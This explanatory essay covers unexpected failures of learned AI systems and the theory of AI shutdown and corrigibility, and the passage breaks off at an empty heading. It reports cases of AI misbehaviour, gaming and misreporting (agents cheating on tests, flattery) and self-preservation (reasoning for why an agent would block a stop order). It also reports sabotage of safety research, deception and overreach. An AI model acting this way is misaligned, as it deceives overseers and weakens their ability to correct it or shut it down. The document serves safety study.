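# Unexpected failures of learned AI systems, and what they mean for safeguards and shutdown

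## What it means for a learned system to fail unexpectedly

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards. Its designers choose the training material and the scoring method, but they don't write the rules the program follows. Chatbots, image generators and software agents are all learned systems, and they sometimes do harmful or baffling things that their designers did not predict. For example, a chatbot may flatter a user who is losing touch with reality, or a coding assistant may delete the code that monitors it. Researchers disagree about what causes these failures, and their disagreement matters for deciding how closely to supervise a system, what to give it access to and how to turn it off.

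### Written rules and learned numbers

In an ordinary program, a person has decided what happens in each case. Payroll software deducts tax because a programmer wrote a line that does so, and if it deducts too much, another programmer can find that line. This can be true of large, complicated programs too. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could have stated the exact meaning of every number in it. This example comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity.

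A learned system contains very little hand-written code. In *A Full Description of an LLM*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B works. A small amount of human-written code does arithmetic on 405 billion numbers, called weights, which determine almost everything about the output. Newer models are larger. The biggest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights.

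### How training sets the numbers

The weights start out random. In the first stage, pre-training, engineers feed the network enormous amounts of text, cut into word fragments called tokens. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (Llama's has 128,256), and the training program compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. Suppose the text runs "the cat sat on the mat", and the network has given "mat" a probability of 0.10. A standard measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 2.30. Calculus then yields a slope for each weight: how much the error would rise or fall if that one weight moved slightly. The program nudges every weight downhill:

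new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

After this one step of gradient descent, "mat" might get a probability of 0.12, and the error drops to 2.12. Meta's engineers ran the procedure over 15.6 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek's over 33 trillion for their largest model. According to Scientific American, Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, once likened a network to a box with millions of knobs, though some networks now have more than a trillion.

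The network learns what words mean and how to multiply without being told, because these abilities lower the error. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a page that begins "What is 347 × 28?" and continues with a worked solution. To predict the rest of the page well, a network needs something that does multiplication. Predicting the rest of a short story takes something that tracks what the characters want.

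After pre-training, a model continues text and is only a rudimentary assistant. Engineers then train it further on selected examples of good answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scorer grades them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Sometimes the score reflects what human raters preferred. For mathematics and computer code, a program can often check the answer directly (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). DeepSeek's engineers trained separate specialists in this way for domains such as mathematics, coding and agent work, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

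This procedure strengthens whatever raised the score, whether or not the designers intended it. When a system earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend, researchers call it reward hacking. For example, an assistant rewarded in training each time a user presses the thumbs-up button can earn that reward with flattery as well as with good advice. Yudkowsky and Soares observe in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that the training data fit "be helpful" and "get people to say you were helpful" equally well, so training gives no reason to expect the system to learn the first rather than the second.

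### Why nobody can check the result in advance

Anyone with access to a trained network can inspect its numbers, but can't simply read its rules from them. Llama's dictionary entry for the word "right" is a list of 16,384 numbers beginning −0.00089, 0.01093, 0.00103. Soares read the first thirty-two aloud and learned nothing about how Llama represents the word. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) compares researchers to a gardener who has watered and weeded a tomato plant but still cannot explain how it works. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of language models, wrote in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

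Researchers can sometimes find the cause of a failure. In 2024 researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, investigated why a small Llama model ranked 9.11 above 9.9. They found strong activity in parts of the network that usually respond to dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed that activity, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky and Soares, who admire this work, add that the same bug in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix. The loss of readable rules also matters outside the laboratory. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a medical team that compared methods for sorting pneumonia patients. Neural networks were right most often, but a cruder, readable method let doctors spot a dangerous rule that sent asthmatics home.

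Testing, the other hope, can cover only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. With Llama's vocabulary, there are about 10^51 different inputs of only ten tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes models that accept a million tokens. In use, models will receive inputs unlike any that were tested. A survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), treats distributional shift, the mismatch between training data and real conditions, as one of two essential causes of misalignment, along with reward hacking. The code around a language model also usually picks each token partly at random, so a model that answers a question well in a test may answer the same question badly later.

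An unexpected failure is one that the tests did not cover and that nobody could have found by reading the weights. It can happen without anyone being careless.

### Agents and written reasoning

An unexpected failure can do more harm when the model is an agent, which takes actions with software tools over many steps without a person approving each one. For example, someone types "find a plumber for Thursday and put it in my calendar", and the agent searches the web, compares prices, sends two emails and edits the calendar. Each step changes the situation for the next, so an early error can affect many later steps before anyone notices it.

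Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without a chain of thought answers "a sugar cube" and gives reasons for that answer. A reasoning model lists several candidates (a pencil, coffee beans, a candle), compares them with the clues and chooses the coffee bean. For people investigating a failure, the chain of thought is often the first clue to what happened. But the same opaque network produces it, and its account of the cause may be wrong.

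### What counts as a motive

When an agent does something alarming, people ask what it wanted. This question doesn't require assuming that the agent has feelings or consciousness. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such incidents, defines motivations as simple, easily described factors that help to explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. For example, approval-seeking is a motivation of a system if an observer can use it to predict what the system will do in new situations as well as the current one.

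People often confuse three questions about a system's motive. Is the motive stable across many situations and repeated attempts? Can anyone explain it? Does it resemble a motive a human might have?

Suppose a chain of bakeries uses an agent to choose its suppliers. In every branch, the agent picks the firm with the shortest quotation, whether the contract is for flour, packaging or cleaning. During its training, the cheapest firms happened to send short quotations, so this habit scored well. The motive is stable, but it does not resemble a human one, since human buyers don't care how long a quotation is. For a year, nobody at the company can explain the agent's choices. Then an employee pads a winning quotation with blank lines, the agent drops that supplier, and the employees can explain its choices in a sentence. They can do so because they have learned more about the agent, whose motive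 is the same as before.

The bakery's managers could easily have misjudged the agent during that year. Seeing no sensible reason for its choices, they might have decided that it was choosing at random and planned for scattered errors, when its error was perfectly regular. Or they might have read a remark about "a dependable firm" in its chain of thought and credited it with the judgement of an experienced buyer.

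### Mistakes and misaligned actions

A motive explains an action but does not show whether the system "knew better". A mistake is a harmful action by a system that did not realise it was causing harm. A misaligned action is one the system took knowing that it violated what its user or developer wanted. The bakery agent's purchases could be either, and the invoices would look the same in both cases. If nothing in the network represents the owners' wish for low prices, the purchases are mistakes, however regular. If the network does represent it and the agent buys by length anyway, they are misaligned actions.

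*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by whether the system "knew", and it gives that word a wide meaning. The test is whether the reason for the harm lay inside the system and its training or in surroundings that the system had no access to. An assistant that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if it had no information about the funeral. A reason inside the system counts as known if researchers could in principle detect it in the network's internal activity, even if the model cannot put it into words. On this reading, a lending model that gives lower scores to minority applicants is misaligned, whether or not anything in it represents that its developers would object.

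That is too wide for choosing safeguards. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses a narrower test, which is that the system knew the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway. This test identifies the systems that should worry a supervisor most, because one that recognises a prohibition and violates it may well violate the next one too. The test can still be hard to apply. The essay acknowledges that one part of a network may drive a behaviour while another part represents a negative judgement of it, and it is not obvious what such a system "knew".

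### Safeguards, and what they are for

A safeguard is anything people put in place to prevent a system's failures or limit the damage. One kind, which Shah and colleagues call a shield, checks each proposed action before it takes effect. Engineers used one to keep an AI-run data-centre cooling system inside safe operating limits. Containment restricts what a system can reach, such as networks, credentials and other machines. The bakery agent, for example, might have a spending cap and no access to the payroll. Shutdown means stopping a running system, from ending one agent's run to cutting the power to a data centre.

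Which of these is enough depends on the failure. Suppose a company finds that its model has deleted the code that monitors it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers two explanations. The model may have been confused and trying to make the program faster, in which case a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the deletion was deliberate subversion, the company has to expect the model to get around the filter, so it needs a stronger and more expensive safeguard.

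Shah and colleagues think that mistakes alone are unlikely to cause severe harm, outside military uses and research into dangerous new technologies. They argue that defences strong enough to stop an adversary should also stop accidents, and that industries have long experience of safety engineering. The argument is reasonable where those defences exist, but companies deploy AI so fast that the defences may not be in place.

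The same difference affects the design of an off switch. For an erratic machine, engineers want a switch that works quickly, triggers on abnormal readings and leaves no job half-finished, and they can test it by pressing it. If the system is a plotting opponent, a successful test proves much less, because the system might comply in the test and resist a real shutdown. The switch must then be beyond the system's reach and must not depend on anything the system reports about itself. Preparing for an opponent costs more and makes the system less useful, but preparing only for an erratic machine could fail badly if the system turns out to be an opponent. There are three main views on which kind of failure to expect.

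Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives a system goals its designers did not choose, and that a sufficiently capable system will pursue those goals consistently, at people's expense. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, expect the failures of capable models on long, hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents, with inconsistent behaviour that serves no goal. Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns to simulate characters from human writing, that later training selects and refines one of them, and that the system's good and bad behaviour largely follows from that character's traits.

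## Failures that designers did not predict

Each of the three views has to be consistent with how learned systems have already behaved. The recorded cases go back more than a decade, to programs far simpler than today's agents. The early cases are still useful because researchers could easily repeat them and change one thing at a time, which is rarely possible after a commercial agent misbehaves.

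### Tiny changes to pictures

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a neural network that recognises a photograph can fail to recognise a nearly identical copy. Networks were getting good at recognising objects in photographs at the time, and it had seemed safe to assume that such small differences would not matter. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the small change that would most increase a network's error on a given picture, and found changes that people could hardly see but that made the network give a wrong answer. A second network, trained on different photographs, also misclassified the altered pictures, so the fault was not specific to one training run. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

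A well-known explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who argued that networks fail because they behave too much like simple linear models. Suppose a linear classifier receives a picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies every brightness by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. The weights have an average size of 0.1, some positive and some negative, and a certain photograph of a cat scores +5. Now someone changes every pixel by 0.01, which is too little to notice, making it darker where the weight is positive and brighter where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the total by only 0.001 on average, but they all push the same way:

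size of each change × average weight × number of pixels = 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10

The score falls from +5 to −5, so the classifier no longer labels the picture "cat". The same procedure would lower the score of a 100-pixel picture by only 0.1. Random changes of the same size would also typically shift the large picture's score by only about 0.1, because most of them would cancel out.

This cancelling helps to explain why ordinary testing missed the problem. Engineers tested networks on natural pictures, and neither natural variation nor random noise is likely to push thousands of pixels in exactly the worst direction. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the networks to a Potemkin village because they worked well on natural data but failed elsewhere. One of their networks misread about 1% of ordinary handwritten digits but 89.4% of digits altered in the worst direction, though people could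 still read them easily. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%. Training on altered digits reduced the error rate on such digits to 17.9%, while training on digits with random noise left it between 86% and 91%.

The linear explanation of adversarial examples holds for linear classifiers, but it may not be why deep networks fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it and found that real networks behaved less linearly in the direction of an adversarial example than in a random direction. Researchers could produce these failures on demand and reduce them through training, but they still disagreed about the cause.

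The problem remains unsolved for image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 classifiers trained to resist such changes. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the most robust one got 93.6% of unaltered pictures right and 75.28% of altered ones. The best classifier without this training gets 99.5% of the unaltered pictures right, so even this partial protection lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

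Classifiers that resist small changes to their input can also categorize images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, which is chance level. This understates their agreement with people, because each choice could match only one classifier in a pair, so the pair had to average 50%. For a fairer comparison, the study tested 17 robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

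### The wrong lesson from the right reward

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the game and rewarded it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its goal did not.

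The reward was exactly what the designers intended. But the coin was at the far right of every training level, so running to the right earned the same reward as seeking the coin, and was apparently easier to learn. A program generated endless new levels to teach skills that would transfer, and a designer might have expected their variety to prevent this failure, but the coin's position never varied. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at seeking it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make an agent find them anywhere.

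Sometimes nobody could predict which of several possible goals a system would learn. In a maze version, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both choices were consistent with its training, and the designers had never specified whether colour or shape mattered.

A success rate reported without a baseline can hide this kind of failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent collected the coin in 59% of levels where it had been moved, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it on the way to the exit, so the 59% rate is weak evidence that the trained agent was seeking the coin.

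Language models can fail to change course when a safe action becomes harmful. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) gave 12 models a choice of actions, then added a fact that made the safe one harmful. For example, waiting may be the cautious choice until a malicious program starts encrypting a company's files. When models had first chosen the safe action, they stuck to it after it became harmful in 32.4% of cases on average, compared with 15.1% on everyday commonsense questions. They often seemed to understand the consequence. When the study asked three of the models directly, they correctly predicted the harm in 84.7% of the cases where they had stuck to the harmful action.

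Some of these models' persistence may come from doubt about the new fact, so it is too soon to conclude that they had learned "pick the cautious-sounding option" as a goal. When Choi and Kwon told seven of the models that the fact was unverified, the rate of persistence rose from 25.0% to 44.4%, and a careful person might also hesitate over an unverified fact.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

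Companies often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on a narrow set of examples. They expect the resulting change to be narrow too. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without mentioning them. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misaligned answers recommended enslaving humans or praised Nazi leaders. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

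In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class. The security holes alone therefore can't be the cause. Something about an assistant giving them to an unsuspecting user also mattered. The effect varied considerably between models, and according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) it was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

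Before publishing, Betley's team asked researchers to rate how surprising they would find each result on a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans. They had thought of fine-tuning as adding a habit to an otherwise unchanged model. Later studies, summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), link the spread to features inside the network that resemble a hostile character.

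A model could go wrong in a similar way even without deliberately harmful examples like those Betley's team chose. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, showed this happening at Anthropic during something close to ordinary training. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew a model could pass by cheating. When the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also worsened on all of their tests for other kinds of misalignment. When asked to help with code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, although nothing in its training had rewarded sabotage.

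The experiment wasn't fully natural, because the planted documents taught the model how to cheat sooner than it might have found out, but the misbehaviour that followed the cheating is still striking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, reports that training on human preferences removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model went on cheating, but much less of the other misbehaviour followed. Rogero adds that researchers still poorly understand why this works.

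Further training can seem to remove a model's misaligned behaviour without removing all of it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest answers. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but some misaligned answers returned, at a low rate, when the prompt resembled the original coding examples. An overall rate can also mislead because models with nearly the same rate can differ substantially in what they do wrong. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found this by scoring eight kinds of behaviour separately.

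### An update that flattered its users

The best-known failure in a released product was a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI made on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. The new version praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had wanted the model to make better use of feedback and memory. It explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May.

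OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company said this weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The same update included several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination had made the model more flattering.

The update passed automated tests of mathematics, coding, general helpfulness and the like, as well as safety tests for dangers such as help with weapons. It also did well in a trial with a small share of real users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's managers weighed that against the good results and launched the update.

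The user trial was the weakest of these checks because it measured much the same user approval that had caused the problem. People who reward flattery with a thumbs-up will probably also like a flattering model in a trial. A larger trial would not have helped OpenAI judge whether the new version was good for users, because it would only have measured their enjoyment more precisely.

### Agents that cheat on long tasks

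Anyone who reads a conversation can see the flattery in it, but when an agent works alone for hours, people often see only the finished product. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI, published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, covering February and March of that year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models.

Agents sometimes pass tests of programming ability by cheating, although the people who set these tests generally assume that an agent that passes can do the task. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agent had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on the longest tasks, which take people many hours. Cheating was much more common on some tasks. Rogero cites METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one benchmark,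 in which agents rebuild complex programs without seeing the original code.

The report also describes 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* rates each one for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five involved both, and in five the agent's actions might have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. If METR has read the records correctly, these were misaligned actions rather than mistakes.

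The 44 incidents are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations and included only the most interesting. Another 21 incidents come from documents Anthropic published about its own models, which may reflect Anthropic's openness as much as its models' behaviour. Two came anonymously from companies. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the collection more informative, but it acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much worse cases.

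METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This pattern is what one would expect from systems whose training rewarded passing tests. The lack of known attempts to gain power is weaker evidence about what more capable systems would do, because a system that sought power but expected to fail might also have held back.

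The UK government's AI Security Institute also found this. In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading models the institute tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### What designers could have foreseen

Some of these failures should not have surprised anyone who knew the field. The US standards agency, NIST, notes that researchers have long known that AI systems exploit loopholes in their tasks. By 2020, researchers at DeepMind had collected many examples. Rogero retells two of them, one about a boat that went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing its race, and one about a robot claw that hovered in front of a ball so that a human judge thought the claw had grabbed it. Langosco and colleagues were looking for goal misgeneralisation when they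 found it, and took some of their designs from earlier proposals. Anthropic researchers published evidence in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery before the update.

The objection is much weaker for adversarial examples and for the spread of misalignment from insecure code, which surprised the people best placed to expect them. Even where experts had predicted a class of failure, they could not say what form it would take. In April 2026 OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT had been mentioning goblins and gremlins so often. According to Rogero, the company had trained a scorer to reward a "nerdy" personality, and the scorer gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Anyone familiar with reward hacking could have predicted that such a scorer would have some odd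 bias, but nobody would have thought to test for goblins in particular.

METR tried out its test tasks on people and AI agents to make the tasks robust to cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the newest models cheated anyway, often successfully. Asking them not to cheat made little difference. In one experiment, the cheating rate was 80% with or without that request, and 95% with an instruction to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Blocking a known way to cheat also has limits, because agents often look for another. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, apparently to find test answers.

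Testing a model against a list of known cheats can show only that it doesn't use those cheats. To catch methods that nobody has thought of, testers can measure cheating directly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini's *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. No honest solution can pass, so every pass counts as cheating, whatever the method. Testers can also examine successes as carefully as failures, because a score alone can greatly overstate a model's skill. Rogero describes how the software company Cursor checked 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. An auditing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions had been retrieved from a known answer instead of worked out.

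Wrong lessons are harder to test for, because someone has to guess what the system may have learned instead. Moving the coin is an obvious test once someone suspects that the agent has only learned to run to the right. A chatbot could have learned many more wrong lessons, and the results on insecure code suggest that testers should at least include prompts that resemble the training data. When a failure belongs to no known class, a test can catch it only by luck. That is a reason to take testers' vague unease seriously, which OpenAI did not do in April 2025, and to release changes so that engineers can reverse them quickly.

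Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The improvement may well be real, but Rogero points to research in which models that behaved honestly on standard tasks began cheating again on harder versions. A low cheating rate is therefore reassuring only for work about as hard as the test.

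## The view that failures come from a stable wrong goal, and its theory of shutdown

An agent that cheats on a hard test after failing to pass it honestly shows a persistence that its training rewarded. Researchers who expect AI systems to have stable wrong goals think that training on hard tasks will keep producing this persistence, and that it will eventually lead agents to resist being shut down. Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known proponents of this view today, though its argument about shutdown goes back to the 2000s.

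### Why most goals favour staying on

Long tasks present obstacles that no training example covered. A system scores better if it finds a way around them than if it gives up, so training strengthens whatever keeps it pursuing an outcome. That outcome may not be the one its designers intended, as the CoinRun experiment showed. Whatever the outcome, a system can usually do more to bring it about while it is running.

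Omohundro (2008) made an early version of this case in *The basic AI drives*, which describes self-protection and similar tendencies as drives that will appear in advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he gave the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play once someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations. Self-preservation is the standard example, and a system can have this aim without fearing death.

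An agent rewarded only for finishing a task can gain by trying to block a stop order, even if the attempt will probably fail. Suppose the agent gets 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, and there is a probability of 0.3 that a person will order it to stop first. If it obeys, its expected reward is 0.7. If blocking the order always works but reduces the reward by 0.05, the expected reward from blocking is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If blocking works only with probability q, the expected reward is 0.7 + 0.3q − 0.05, which is better than obeying whenever q is above one in six.

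An agent can resist shutdown only if it has information about the stop order and some way to interfere with it. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has neither, so any goal it might have doesn't affect whether people can turn it off. Agents that can browse the web and run code may have both.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky et al., 2015) describes an agent that maximises one goal when its programmers meant to give it another. If they fix the mistake, the agent will no longer pursue its present goal, so it has a reason to stop them, even if it understands what they meant. It might also behave as they wish until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, so people who hold this view are only partly reassured by good behaviour in tests.

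The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the calculation leaves out everything else the agent might care about. An agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, so self-preservation can serve one goal and damage another. In the example, an agent that assigns disobedience a penalty of more than 0.25 will obey. Thorstad adds that worries about catastrophe need a stronger claim, that agents will resist shutdown even when continuing would lead to disaster, and that a disaster would damage many goals.

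Thorstad is right that Bostrom's thesis alone doesn't settle the matter. But the weight an agent must give to avoiding disobedience, if it is to stay obedient, grows with the value of finishing the task. If that value is 10 instead of 1, the weight must exceed 2.95, and nobody can yet measure such a weight in a trained network.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, tries to show what training will tend to produce. They consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training, where it can shut down or move on to other states, some of which it can keep revisiting. If a reward function makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these recurring states produces a function under which shutting down is no longer best, as long as the agent gives enough weight to future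 rewards. The new function fits the training data just as well, because training never covered these states. Many recurring states allow many such swaps, so only a small minority of the functions that fit the data then favour shutdown.

The proof assumes that training is equally likely to produce any function that fits the training data. Thorstad finds this implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake won't steal an albino one just because it's new to them, and large networks also apply what they learn to new cases. That seems a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that networks will learn the intended lessons. The maze agent's choices were far from random, but nobody had foreseen that it would usually choose the yellow gem over the red line.

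### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

Soares and colleagues called a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. It should tolerate or assist their efforts to change it or switch it off, and not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and make sure any systems it builds are corrigible too.

They doubted that penalties for listed bad behaviours would achieve this, because the agent would still have a reason to look for whatever the list had missed. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil. They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist, and they used a shutdown button as a small model of the problem.

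One obvious design rewards the agent for shutting down on request. If that reward is s in the example above, obeying is worth 0.7 + 0.3s and blocking is still worth 0.95, so the agent blocks if s is below about 0.83. Suppose the agent can also provoke a stop order, perhaps by doing something alarming, and loses 0.05 by doing so, as it does by blocking. Provoking one is then worth s − 0.05, which is better than waiting if s is above about 1.07. The designers have to set s between those limits, which move closer together as the loss from blocking or provoking shrinks. The right value also changes as the agent works. If the task turns out to be worth 2, an agent with s at 1 has a reason to block again.

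In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) deliberately accept one side of this trade-off. Their agent's goal is to be shut down, and it does useful work as a means to that goal. If it gained access to its own off button, it would press it, so an escape would end with the system off. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent might threaten or harm people to make them press the button, but Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious.

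Utility indifference aims for the exact balance and keeps adjusting it. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, started from a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI would simply take control of the detonator or the person, unless it did not care whether the explosives went off. The version that Soares and colleagues analysed adds a correction to whatever the agent receives for shutting down:

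correction = expected normal utility if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown utility if somebody does

The agent recalculates the correction for each action it considers. Its expected total is therefore the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to give up even a little of that total to make a press more or less likely. Soares and colleagues proved this for a simple model with three time steps, and also proved that the agent shuts down once it observes a press.

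They also found two serious faults. An agent that receives full compensation for being shut down has no reason to prepare for it. If it is writing the software for a fleet of construction machines, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make them halt when someone presses the button, however badly machines that keep going would score under its shutdown goal.

The other, stranger fault is that the agent can gain by arranging to be shut down when things go badly. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected normal utility without a press is 10, and the correction gives the agent that same 10 when it is shut down. Building the arm is therefore worth 10. Soares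 and colleagues called this "managing the news". A more capable agent with this design might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in every case where it lost. It would also have a reason to interfere with people who planned to shut it down after an outcome that it rated highly.

Some later designs rank the goals instead of balancing them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes that the shutdown instruction should count for infinitely more than the task, so that the agent considers the task only when choosing among options that respect the instruction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly ranks four safety goals above the task, and proves that in a single step the best policy leaves the chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. It also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people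 are logically independent, so an agent that always accepts correction may still do more harm than good.

Soares and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent that gives absolute priority to protecting its shutdown behaviour might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. A larger problem is that these proofs assume an agent that maximises a given formula, and no training method reliably installs a chosen formula in a network.

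### Interruptions during learning

People also interrupt agents that are still learning, and the agents can learn from being interrupted. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises a 2016 argument by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong that such an agent may learn to avoid interruption by disabling the stop button.

Orseau and Armstrong propose training agents with a learning method called Q-learning, or with a modified form of another called SARSA, so that interruptions don't change what the agents prefer. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the few proposals that researchers have tested in experiments. As an example, a farm robot can take a short route past a pond, worth 10 if it reaches the end, or a long route worth 6. Half the time, a worker stops it at the pond and it gets nothing. Standard SARSA, a common method, rates each action by what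 the robot actually went on to do, so it values the short route at about 5 and the robot learns to take the long one. Q-learning rates an action by the best step available afterwards. At the pond, that step is to carry on, so the short route keeps its value of 10 and the robot still prefers it.

Safe interruptibility deals only with what an agent learns from being interrupted. An agent that understands its situation well enough to compare 0.95 with 0.7 can see that an interruption would leave it worse off, even if it has never been interrupted. The usual methods for training language-model agents also use what actually happened after each action, and in that respect they are closer to ordinary SARSA.

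### The off-switch game

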